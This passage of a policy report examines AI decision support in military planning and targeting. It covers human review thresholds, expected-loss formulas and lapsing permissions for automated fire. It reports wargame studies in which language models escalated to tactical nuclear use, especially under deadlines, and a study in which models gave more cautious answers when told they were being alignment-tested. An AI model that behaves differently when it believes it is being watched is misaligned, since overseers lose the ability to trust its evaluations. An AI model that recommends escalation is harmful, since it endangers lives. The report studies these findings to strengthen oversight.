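**Deadlines and wording strongly affect models' decisions.** In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. However, *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) supports the finding. In its 320 games with four models, 65 percent of the basic games ended in war, compared with 100 percent when the models were told the game would last exactly ten rounds. Letting the players communicate reduced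 the share to 42.5 percent.

This may be sound reasoning about the game, since a player has less reason to cooperate when no later round remains. But real planning often involves deadlines, and a staff that includes one in its request may get more aggressive advice without realizing why. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found a similar effect when a dispute over Greenland was framed around coercion. Escalation rose in all eight models tested, from 10.7 to 28.6 percent overall.

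The newest models in these studies are just as sensitive to wording. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Grok 4.5, how willing they would be to start a war. Adding one sentence saying the model was being tested for alignment with human values lowered average willingness from about 21 to 7 out of 100. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models before the sentence was added, and civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 models afterward. A model that looks cautious in an announced safety test may therefore give different advice in a headquarters.

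These studies don't establish whether newer models escalate less, because they used different tests. GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers on escalation in the multiple-choice test, but it used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 percent of Payne's games. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a game gives a model many chances to escalate, but the test format matters at least as much as the model's age. To find out whether an update is safer, a force would have to run the old and new versions on the same scenarios, with its own instructions and without telling the models they are being tested.

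### Boundaries for a plan

A force can't base a decision boundary on a plan's accuracy, but it can break the plan into parts and set different rules for each. The rules for the river crossing might look like this.

| Part of the plan | How to check it | What the software may do without a decision |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge is standing and will carry a tank. | An engineer's report and an image from the past 12 hours. | Block any plan that fails the check. |
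| The tanks have enough fuel. | Current supply records. | Block the plan and request a fuel delivery. |
| The enemy will withdraw on Wednesday. | Signs that staff list beforehand, such as trucks moving west by noon. | Send an unarmed drone to look, and suspend the plan if the signs don't appear. |
| The northern bridge is the best choice. | Comparison with other plans and with the officers' own judgment. | Draft orders, but not send them. |

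**Software should check facts and limits automatically.** These checks matter more as plans grow longer. If a plan depends on ten separate facts, each 97 percent likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is 74 percent. Software can check fuel, range, weather and no-strike lists for all 300 options before anyone reads them. The checking program should be separate from the one that writes the plans.

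**The options must differ in substance.** Three routes to the same bridge are variations of one option. Staff can test this by looking for a single enemy action that would defeat every plan. They can also ask the model the same question several times, with and without the deadline. If it recommends crossing in three runs and waiting in two, they should see that split, not just the majority answer.

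**People could judge first.** Like target analysts, officers could record their own view before they see the software's. They could take ten minutes to write down what they expect the enemy to do, how they would respond and what evidence would change their minds. The case for this rule is indirect. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that the way decision support software frames a choice can undermine careful judgment, but they don't test a remedy. Ten minutes adds little to a day of planning, but it adds about half again when people can produce a plan in 19 minutes, so a hurried staff might ask only one officer to do it.

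**Approving a plan should not approve every action in it.** Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that one function of this kind of software is to create and send orders automatically. One click on a plan could therefore send dozens of orders, including some for strikes two days later. Approving the river crossing should not approve artillery fire on the far bank. Each strike needs its own target validation when it is due, and each step that the brigade can't undo needs its own decision.

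### Options the software never shows

Talbert's warning about candidate buildings that the commander never sees also applies to plans. It is a serious objection to all of these rules, and the experiments support it. Payne's games offered eight possible concessions, from a minor one to complete surrender, but none of the three models used any of them, even when losing. A staff that relied on such a model for ideas might never see a compromise.

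A fixed list of choices can also leave out options that models would choose. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of their questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers on arms control. All 14 answers proposed conditional cooperation, which was not on the original list.

The officers' own notes are the best protection, because they are written before the software narrows the choice. A force can also keep a short list of options that every planning session must consider, such as waiting, withdrawing and negotiating, and require a written reason for dropping each one. If software cuts 300 options to three, the rule it uses is a large part of the decision, so a named officer should approve that rule. The staff should also read a random sample of the discarded plans. If one in ten of those plans is better than the ones on the screen, a sample of 20 has about an 88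 percent chance of including at least one better plan.

None of this helps with a plan that neither the software nor the staff has thought of. Human staffs have always had that problem, and software that suggests unfamiliar options may reduce it. The danger is greater if every headquarters uses the same model, because they may all overlook the same plan. Exercises can partly measure the software's effect. Experienced planners could prepare problems that have a good but unusual solution, then count how often staffs find it with and without the software.

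## When an output may be acted on without review

A tank's active protection system has about a second to stop a rocket, so it already acts on outputs that nobody has reviewed. A staff choosing between two bridges, by contrast, usually has time to debate the choice. People disagree about how much further a force should go in acting without review.

### The argument for skipping review

An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that human review has become a handicap in some kinds of fighting. Review should be removed if the full argument's three premises all hold: the enemy acts faster, the time spent on review decides the outcome, and the machine alone errs no more often than the machine and its reviewer together.

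**The enemy acts faster.** The best evidence comes from cyber defense. The Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker, measures the average time between when a software flaw is announced and the first observed attack that uses it. According to The Cipher Brief, that average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. General Chris Donahue, who led the Army corps that passed Maven's detections to Ukraine, expects the same pressure on the battlefield. "Your adversaries are going to choose for you that you have to do this," he told Manson, as Kraus reports.

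The best objection is that an enemy's speed matters only when both sides are racing for the same thing. A Chinese staff that picks its targets in one second doesn't make a parked launcher drive away any sooner. Donahue's claim is also a prediction, though supporters can reply that a force that waits for proof will then need years to catch up. That justifies building and testing an automatic mode now, but it is a weak reason to switch it on before the threat appears.

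Review often causes no decisive delay, because it can run alongside something slower. If a missile takes 15 minutes to reach a target launcher and its crew can divert it in flight, a ten-minute review doesn't delay the strike. Steve Hall, a deputy director at the imagery agency NGA, said in July that intelligence has to lead to action "within minutes," according to USGIF's *GEOINTeraction Tuesday*, and even that standard leaves time for a short review.

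The average delay from review doesn't reflect the worst moments, such as when forty drones arrive together or jamming cuts off the reviewer entirely. Both happen, so a force has to measure the delay for each kind of decision, counting only the time that review adds once everything else is ready.

**The machine errs no more than a reviewed process.** A Maven team member who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011 told Manson, "The machine can't be worse than a human." Another blamed Google's resistance to Maven for the American drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. The fact that people made that mistake without Maven's help isn't evidence that software would have avoided it. A Google engineer who opposed the project complained that those who say AI will save lives "don't really specify how."

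The premise also needs a comparison between the software alone and the software with a reviewer, on the same cases. Neither team member offered one. The public figures for Maven compare it with analysts working separately, and the analysts did better.

The Cipher Brief replies that reviewers can't know whether the machine is right unless they redo its work, in which case it saves little time. But a reviewer can also check one decisive fact, such as by radioing a nearby unit to ask whether the launcher is made of plywood, without repeating the analysis of a thousand images. The Cipher Brief accepts that people still catch errors that AI is bad at recognizing, though it expects such errors to become rarer.

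Even if all the premises are true, they don't show that review should be removed. The force could instead train better reviewers, give the software a narrower job, slow down or hold fire. The Cipher Brief agrees in part, recommending that forces either make the human role genuine or admit that the decision is autonomous and design the controls for that. The argument for removing review succeeds where no other option exists, which is true of the rocket and of very little else in a targeting cell.

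### The argument for a person in every lethal decision

The opposite view is that a person should decide on each use of force that may kill, partly because a court can't punish a program. Santoro answers in a Modern War Institute essay that military law already separates honest mistakes from negligence and intentional wrongdoing. Courts could treat an engineer who ignored a known fault differently from one who followed the rules and was unlucky. The best reply is that when twenty people each hold a small share of the blame, an inquiry may end with nobody answering for the deaths. Naming one officer to switch the system on and answer for what it does, as the captain of an Aegis ship does, would largely solve this without requiring that officer to approve each shot.

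Another reason for human review is that a person may notice something no rule foresaw, such as a white flag. Santoro objects that a rushed operator knows no more than the system. This applies to a missile attack, but before a strike on a building there is usually time to consult another source.

Some people also hold that it is wrong in itself for a machine to choose who dies. A ban on unreviewed lethal force, strictly applied, could leave a tank crew to die from a rocket that an interceptor would have stopped. Defenders of the ban can reply that stopping a rocket isn't choosing who dies. That reply holds for the tank but not for longer-range air defense, where a system meant to stop munitions can mistake a crewed aircraft for one. A Patriot computer classified a British Tornado as a missile, and the Patriot crew shot it down, killing two airmen.

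In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain*, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said full autonomy is "certainly not an American way of war for offensive operations," but "probably" is for defensive ones. He deferred to his superiors on the question. This distinction is a sensible default because an attacker, unlike a defender, can usually choose when to act. It still needs exceptions, since a defensive weapon shot down the Tornado.

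### A rule for weighing the costs

The law of war prohibits deliberately attacking civilians, skipping a feasible check that the target is military, and launching an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive for the military advantage. No calculation can make these lawful. Acting without review doesn't necessarily break these rules, but someone has to apply them before switching on the automatic mode. If applying them requires a person to look at the particular target, the force must have someone do so or hold fire.

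Among the lawful options, the choice depends on four quantities:

- *e*, the share of the system's proposed actions that are wrong;
- *L*, the loss from one wrong action;
- *r*, the share of wrong actions that review catches; and
- *D*, the average cost of the delay that review adds.

Reviewing an output prevents an average loss of *e* × *r* × *L* and costs *D*. Skipping review therefore pays only when

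*e* × *r* × *L* < *D*.

Suppose a delay does 1 unit of harm, a wrong action does 1,000, and reviewers catch half the errors, with harm measured in whatever units the force uses to compare outcomes. The force may then act on an output without review only if the probability of error, *e*, is below 1/500, or 0.002.

The worse reviewers are at catching errors, the easier this rule makes it to justify removing them. If they are so hurried that they catch only 5 percent of errors, the limit on *e* rises to 0.02. The Cipher Brief describes how Microsoft had engineers in China maintain US government cloud systems and hired American "digital escorts" to enter their changes. The escorts often didn't understand what they were entering. The rule's reasoning would favor giving the engineers direct access, a conclusion few people would accept.

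Acting without review must also be better than doing nothing. If a correct action gains 10 units and a wrong one loses 1,000, acting without review gains (1 − *e*) × 10 − *e* × 1,000 units on average, where *e* is the probability of error. This is positive only when *e* is below about 0.0099. The table compares the options when reviewers catch half the errors.

| Wrong actions per 1,000 | Act without review | Act after review | Do nothing |
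|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.99 | 8.49 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.95 | 6.45 | 0 |
| 20 | −10.2 | −1.2 | 0 |

At 20 wrong actions per 1,000, the force should hold fire or improve its reviewers. If the reviewers caught 80 percent of errors instead of half, acting after review would be worth 4.8 units. If they caught only 5 percent, the cost rule would rate acting with review and acting without it equally, at a loss of 10.2 units.

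Reviewers also reject some correct actions, as the Vincennes example showed. If they wrongly reject 3 percent, review adds another 0.3 units of loss, and the limit for skipping review rises from 0.002 to about 0.0026.

The error rate *e* in this rule is the share of the system's flags that are wrong. It was about 0.68 for the detector that searched 10,000 objects for 100 targets. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that *e* is below 0.002 takes about 1,500 consecutive correct flags in the conditions where the force will use the system.

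The loss is harder to set because it requires assigning a number to deaths. A commander who enters 100 instead of 1,000 raises the limit on *e* tenfold, so someone who isn't waiting for the strike should set the figure in advance. A hundred copies of a program can also make the same mistake in a single night, and the rule accounts for only one mistake at a time. Capping the number of unreviewed actions limits that damage.

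### Eight criteria and seven cases

For most decisions nobody will know all four quantities, but staff can ask about what determines them. *L* depends on how much harm a wrong action would do and whether anyone can reverse it, and *D* depends on the time available. How far to trust an estimate of *e* depends on whether the setting is bounded, the error rate has been tested and the data are current. Being able to stop the system limits how many mistakes it makes, and someone must be accountable for them.

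A force shouldn't add these criteria up as points, because a very short deadline can't make up for a missing test. The first three determine how strict a force must be about the other five. If the harm is serious and permanent, the force needs all five before it acts without review.

| Case | Harm if wrong, and can anyone reverse it? | Time available | Setting, tests and data | Who can stop it, and who answers? | Act without review? |
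|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming rocket fired at a tank | Fragments may injure soldiers nearby. Permanent. | About a second | The space around the tank. Live firings can measure errors. Live radar. | The crew can switch the mode off. Their commander answers. | Yes, unless soldiers are walking alongside. |
| Unidentified aircraft near a base | Death of a friendly or civilian crew. Permanent. | Seconds to minutes | A fixed zone. Good tests on clear nights, few in fog. A dead transponder misleads the software. | The duty officer can stop it while the link works. The base commander answers. | Only against small drones, in tested conditions and outside landing lanes. |
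| Parked vehicle | Death of occupants and people nearby. Permanent. | Usually minutes to hours | Roads and towns with decoys and civilian traffic. Error rates vary by place. | The commander can stop it before launch, and sometimes after. | No. |
| Person | Death. Permanent. | Usually minutes or more | Almost anywhere. A surrender or a wound can change the person's legal status at once. | The commander, as for the vehicle. | No. |
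| Sensor re-tasking | A gap in coverage elsewhere. A later pass may fill it. | Minutes | Approved sensors and areas. Past schedules supply test cases. | The collection manager. | Yes, except for sensors that warn of attack. |
| Cyber defense: disconnecting a computer | Lost work or a dead weapon console. Staff can usually reconnect it quickly. | Minutes or less | The force's own network. Staff can test on a copy. Live logs. | The network's duty officer. | Yes for office computers. No for weapons, hospitals or other people's networks. |
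| Intelligence report | Depends on what readers do. A correction can't undo a strike. | Minutes to hours | Any place the sensors cover. Every image has a date. | The agency can withdraw it and answers for it. | Yes to circulate it with a label. No to strike on it. |

The rocket and aircraft cases resemble the defensive weapons that Directive 3000.09 exempts from senior review. This report treats the two cases differently because an aircraft may have people in it.

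Requiring review, as for the parked vehicles, is hardest to defend when a launcher is raising a missile aimed at a city. Suppose a full review carries an expected loss of 200 units because the missile may launch first, while a correct strike gains 500. With *L* still at 1,000 and reviewers catching half the errors, an unreviewed strike has the highest expected value even if nearly a third of such alarms are wrong. But a person can see from live video in a few seconds whether a missile is rising, so that check is still feasible and the law still requires it. If jamming prevents even that, the commander needs a boundary written beforehand, perhaps one limited to raised launchers in an area that staff have recently confirmed is empty of civilians.

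**Moving a satellite.** NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes a planned service that will continuously present options to the people who manage collection, who would still make the choice. It would be reasonable to let software make routine changes without review, since a mistake usually means a missed picture. However, an enemy who works out the software's rule could use decoys to draw satellites away from a real movement of forces. Limiting the share of sensors that software may move in an hour would reduce this risk.

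The Cipher Brief separates reversible actions from irreversible ones, and contained effects from uncontained ones. In cyber defense, these distinctions matter more than the label "cyber." Suppose wrongly disconnecting an office computer loses two hours of work, waiting for an analyst loses an average of one hour per alarm, and analysts catch 90 percent of false alarms. Acting at once then loses less time than waiting, even if half the alarms are false. If the computer controls air defenses, a wrong disconnection might be as harmful as losing 1,000 hours of work, and acting at once is better only if fewer than about one alarm in 900 is false. Acting against the machines an attacker is using carries another risk, because they may belong to a hospital the attacker has broken into.

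### The five-second proposal

In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, Jacqueline Viteznik proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for review between a machine's lethal recommendation and the attack. The rule would cover attacks on people and on "platforms," meaning vehicles, ships and aircraft. It would exclude systems that stop munitions already in flight, such as the Trophy system on tanks and guns that shoot down mortar shells. Commanders could waive the rule for operational need, and any service could require a longer wait.

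The number comes mainly from research on drivers who take back control from a self-driving car. Drivers with less than about three seconds can't form even a minimal picture of the road, and understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. Viteznik takes an upper limit from combat studies in which ten-second delays in position updates made identification much worse.

Neither the driving research nor the combat studies are a close comparison. A driver who looks up can see the road, but an analyst has to open other files to find out whether a building is a school. Viteznik describes the driving research as a substitute for direct evidence, which is limited. The combat studies measured the effect of old data, so they don't show that ten seconds of thought does harm if the display stays current.

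The Tornado case also counts against the proposal. Americans for Responsible Innovation says the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds from detection to impact, while the British investigation reported that the crew had about a minute to decide. On either figure, the crew had more than five seconds and still fired. Viteznik admits that the rule wouldn't have solved that problem, but thinks it could "make a fix possible." A longer pause would have helped mainly by giving the computer time to reclassify the jet.

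The same case reveals a flaw in the exclusion for incoming munitions, because the computer had misclassified the Tornado as one of these munitions. If the exclusion depends on how the software classifies a target, the rule won't cover the most dangerous mistakes. Congress could avoid this by exempting named short-range systems, such as Trophy, and requiring any system that can reach a crewed aircraft to pass tests before it is exempted.

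Commanders would waive the rule for urgent decisions, but its default also covers decisions that aren't urgent, for which five seconds is far too little. A force could then count five seconds of staring at a screen as a review, even though the figure is proposed as a minimum. The proposal also leaves open whether the weapon may fire if the person does nothing.

Still, the rule would impose little burden, since even at the pace the Army hopes for, a cell of 20 would have more than a minute per decision. It would also force designers to build in a pause and a way to cancel. A stronger law would keep the five seconds as a technical minimum and require each force to plant errors and measure how long its reviewers need to catch a stated share of them. That time would appropriately differ between reviewing a ship's radar and reviewing a target folder.

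### Reports that no person has touched

NGA has already published intelligence without human review. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that in June 2025 Whitworth announced a standard label reading "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). He explained that "no human hands" take part in filling in the template for such a report or in sending it out. Whitworth said commanders, the defense secretary and the president should know when a product they are reading is "100 percent machine-generated."

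The label distinguishes whether software interpreted the image or only sent the report out. Software also writes the label, using information about that product. NGA declined to release an example.

There is a good argument for publishing detections without review. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, said the agency receives millions of detections a day. Looking at each one for ten seconds would take about 2,800 hours per million, or a full working day for some 350 analysts. Most detections will never matter to anyone, and a detection is of no use if nobody reads it.

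Whitworth told the same June audience, however, that a person may need to double-check the model in targeting, warning and the safety of navigation. In his May keynote he called warning and positive identification a "no-fail mission." But at the Council on Foreign Relations he had used those same three areas to sum up NGA's whole mission. If all three need a human check, it is hard to tell which reports need none, and NGA has not published a list. Routine counts of ships in a port might qualify, though a sudden drop in the count could itself be a warning of war.

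It is unclear whether these reports continue. Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp took over from Whitworth in November 2025. She told Congress in April 2026 that analysts use computer vision to sort, interpret and distribute intelligence faster (*Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp*, 2026). In May she said humans remain in the loop "on decisions that matter the most" (Breaking Defense, *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT*, 2026). She promised an AI framework "very soon," but it was still forthcoming on June 16, when another NGA official described analysts adding their judgment after a computer-vision pass (MeriTalk, *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*). These remarks are consistent with the agency reviewing everything important, but they don't rule out unreviewed reports on less important matters.

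The NGA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) says NGA made significant progress on Maven but had no formal process for prioritizing and standardizing Maven's AI capabilities. That finding concerns management and isn't evidence that any report was wrong.

The greater risk comes from where the reports go next. Hall wants NGA to send machine-readable intelligence directly to command systems, using ordinary automation instead of AI because it gives the same result every time. This makes delivery more reliable, but a reliable script will deliver a false detection as consistently as a correct one. A label meant to warn human readers has no effect if the report goes to a program next.

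A machine-generated report could lead to an attack that nobody decided on, as Gatehouse's map entry did in the farm case. NGA's label should therefore be a data field that other software must read, and targeting software should block the report from being used as positive identification until a person has checked it. The field should also identify the original image, so that three automated reports on one photograph aren't counted as three sources. Human readers would benefit more from the model's tested error rate for that kind of object and terrain than from being told that no person helped produce the report.

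### When permission should lapse

A permission to act without review depends on facts that can change overnight, so it should end automatically unless someone renews it. Otherwise it continues until somebody notices a problem, and the people best placed to notice are busy. Permission should lapse when

- its period ends or the system reaches its limit on unreviewed actions;
- anyone changes the model, the sensors, the settings or the sources of data;
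- the weather, terrain or targets differ from those in the tests;
- a required input fails or becomes too old;
- civilians move into the area, or the rules of engagement change;
- the accountable officer leaves the post without a named replacement; or
- the emergency that justified it ends.

It is easy to forget that permission to skip review depends on how urgent the situation is. A commander may allow automatic fire during a mass attack because each second counts. Once the attack is over, the harm from delay might fall from 1 unit to 0.1, and the highest error rate at which skipping review is justified would fall in proportion, from 0.002 to 0.0002. The same software may then need review even though its error rate hasn't changed.

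Permission to act without review can also lapse when the system behaves unusually, and a force can base the threshold on signs that appear before anyone dies. Suppose Gatehouse's radar and thermal camera normally disagree on 10 of the 500 objects they track each night. If permission lapses at 20 disagreements in a night, chance alone would trigger the rule on fewer than one night in a hundred. If new decoys raised the disagreement rate from 2 to 5 percent, the rule would have about an 87 percent chance of triggering on the first night.

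One wrong lethal action should also suspend permission, because the same cause may be present at every other base that uses the software, and investigators need to find it before the next aircraft arrives. This applies even if the system is performing as promised. A single mistake is weak evidence that the tests were wrong, since a system with a true error rate of 0.002 has a 63 percent chance of making at least one error in 500 actions.

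An enemy who learns about the 20 disagreements can exploit automatic lapse by flying cheap, odd-looking decoys past the sensors an hour before the real attack. A lapse at Gatehouse should therefore return each firing decision to the duty officer instead of shutting the launchers down, and the crew should practice firing that way. One officer can probably handle two or three drones. Against forty, the commander might let the officer restore automatic fire once, for ten minutes, if the identification receiver still works and no friendly aircraft is missing.
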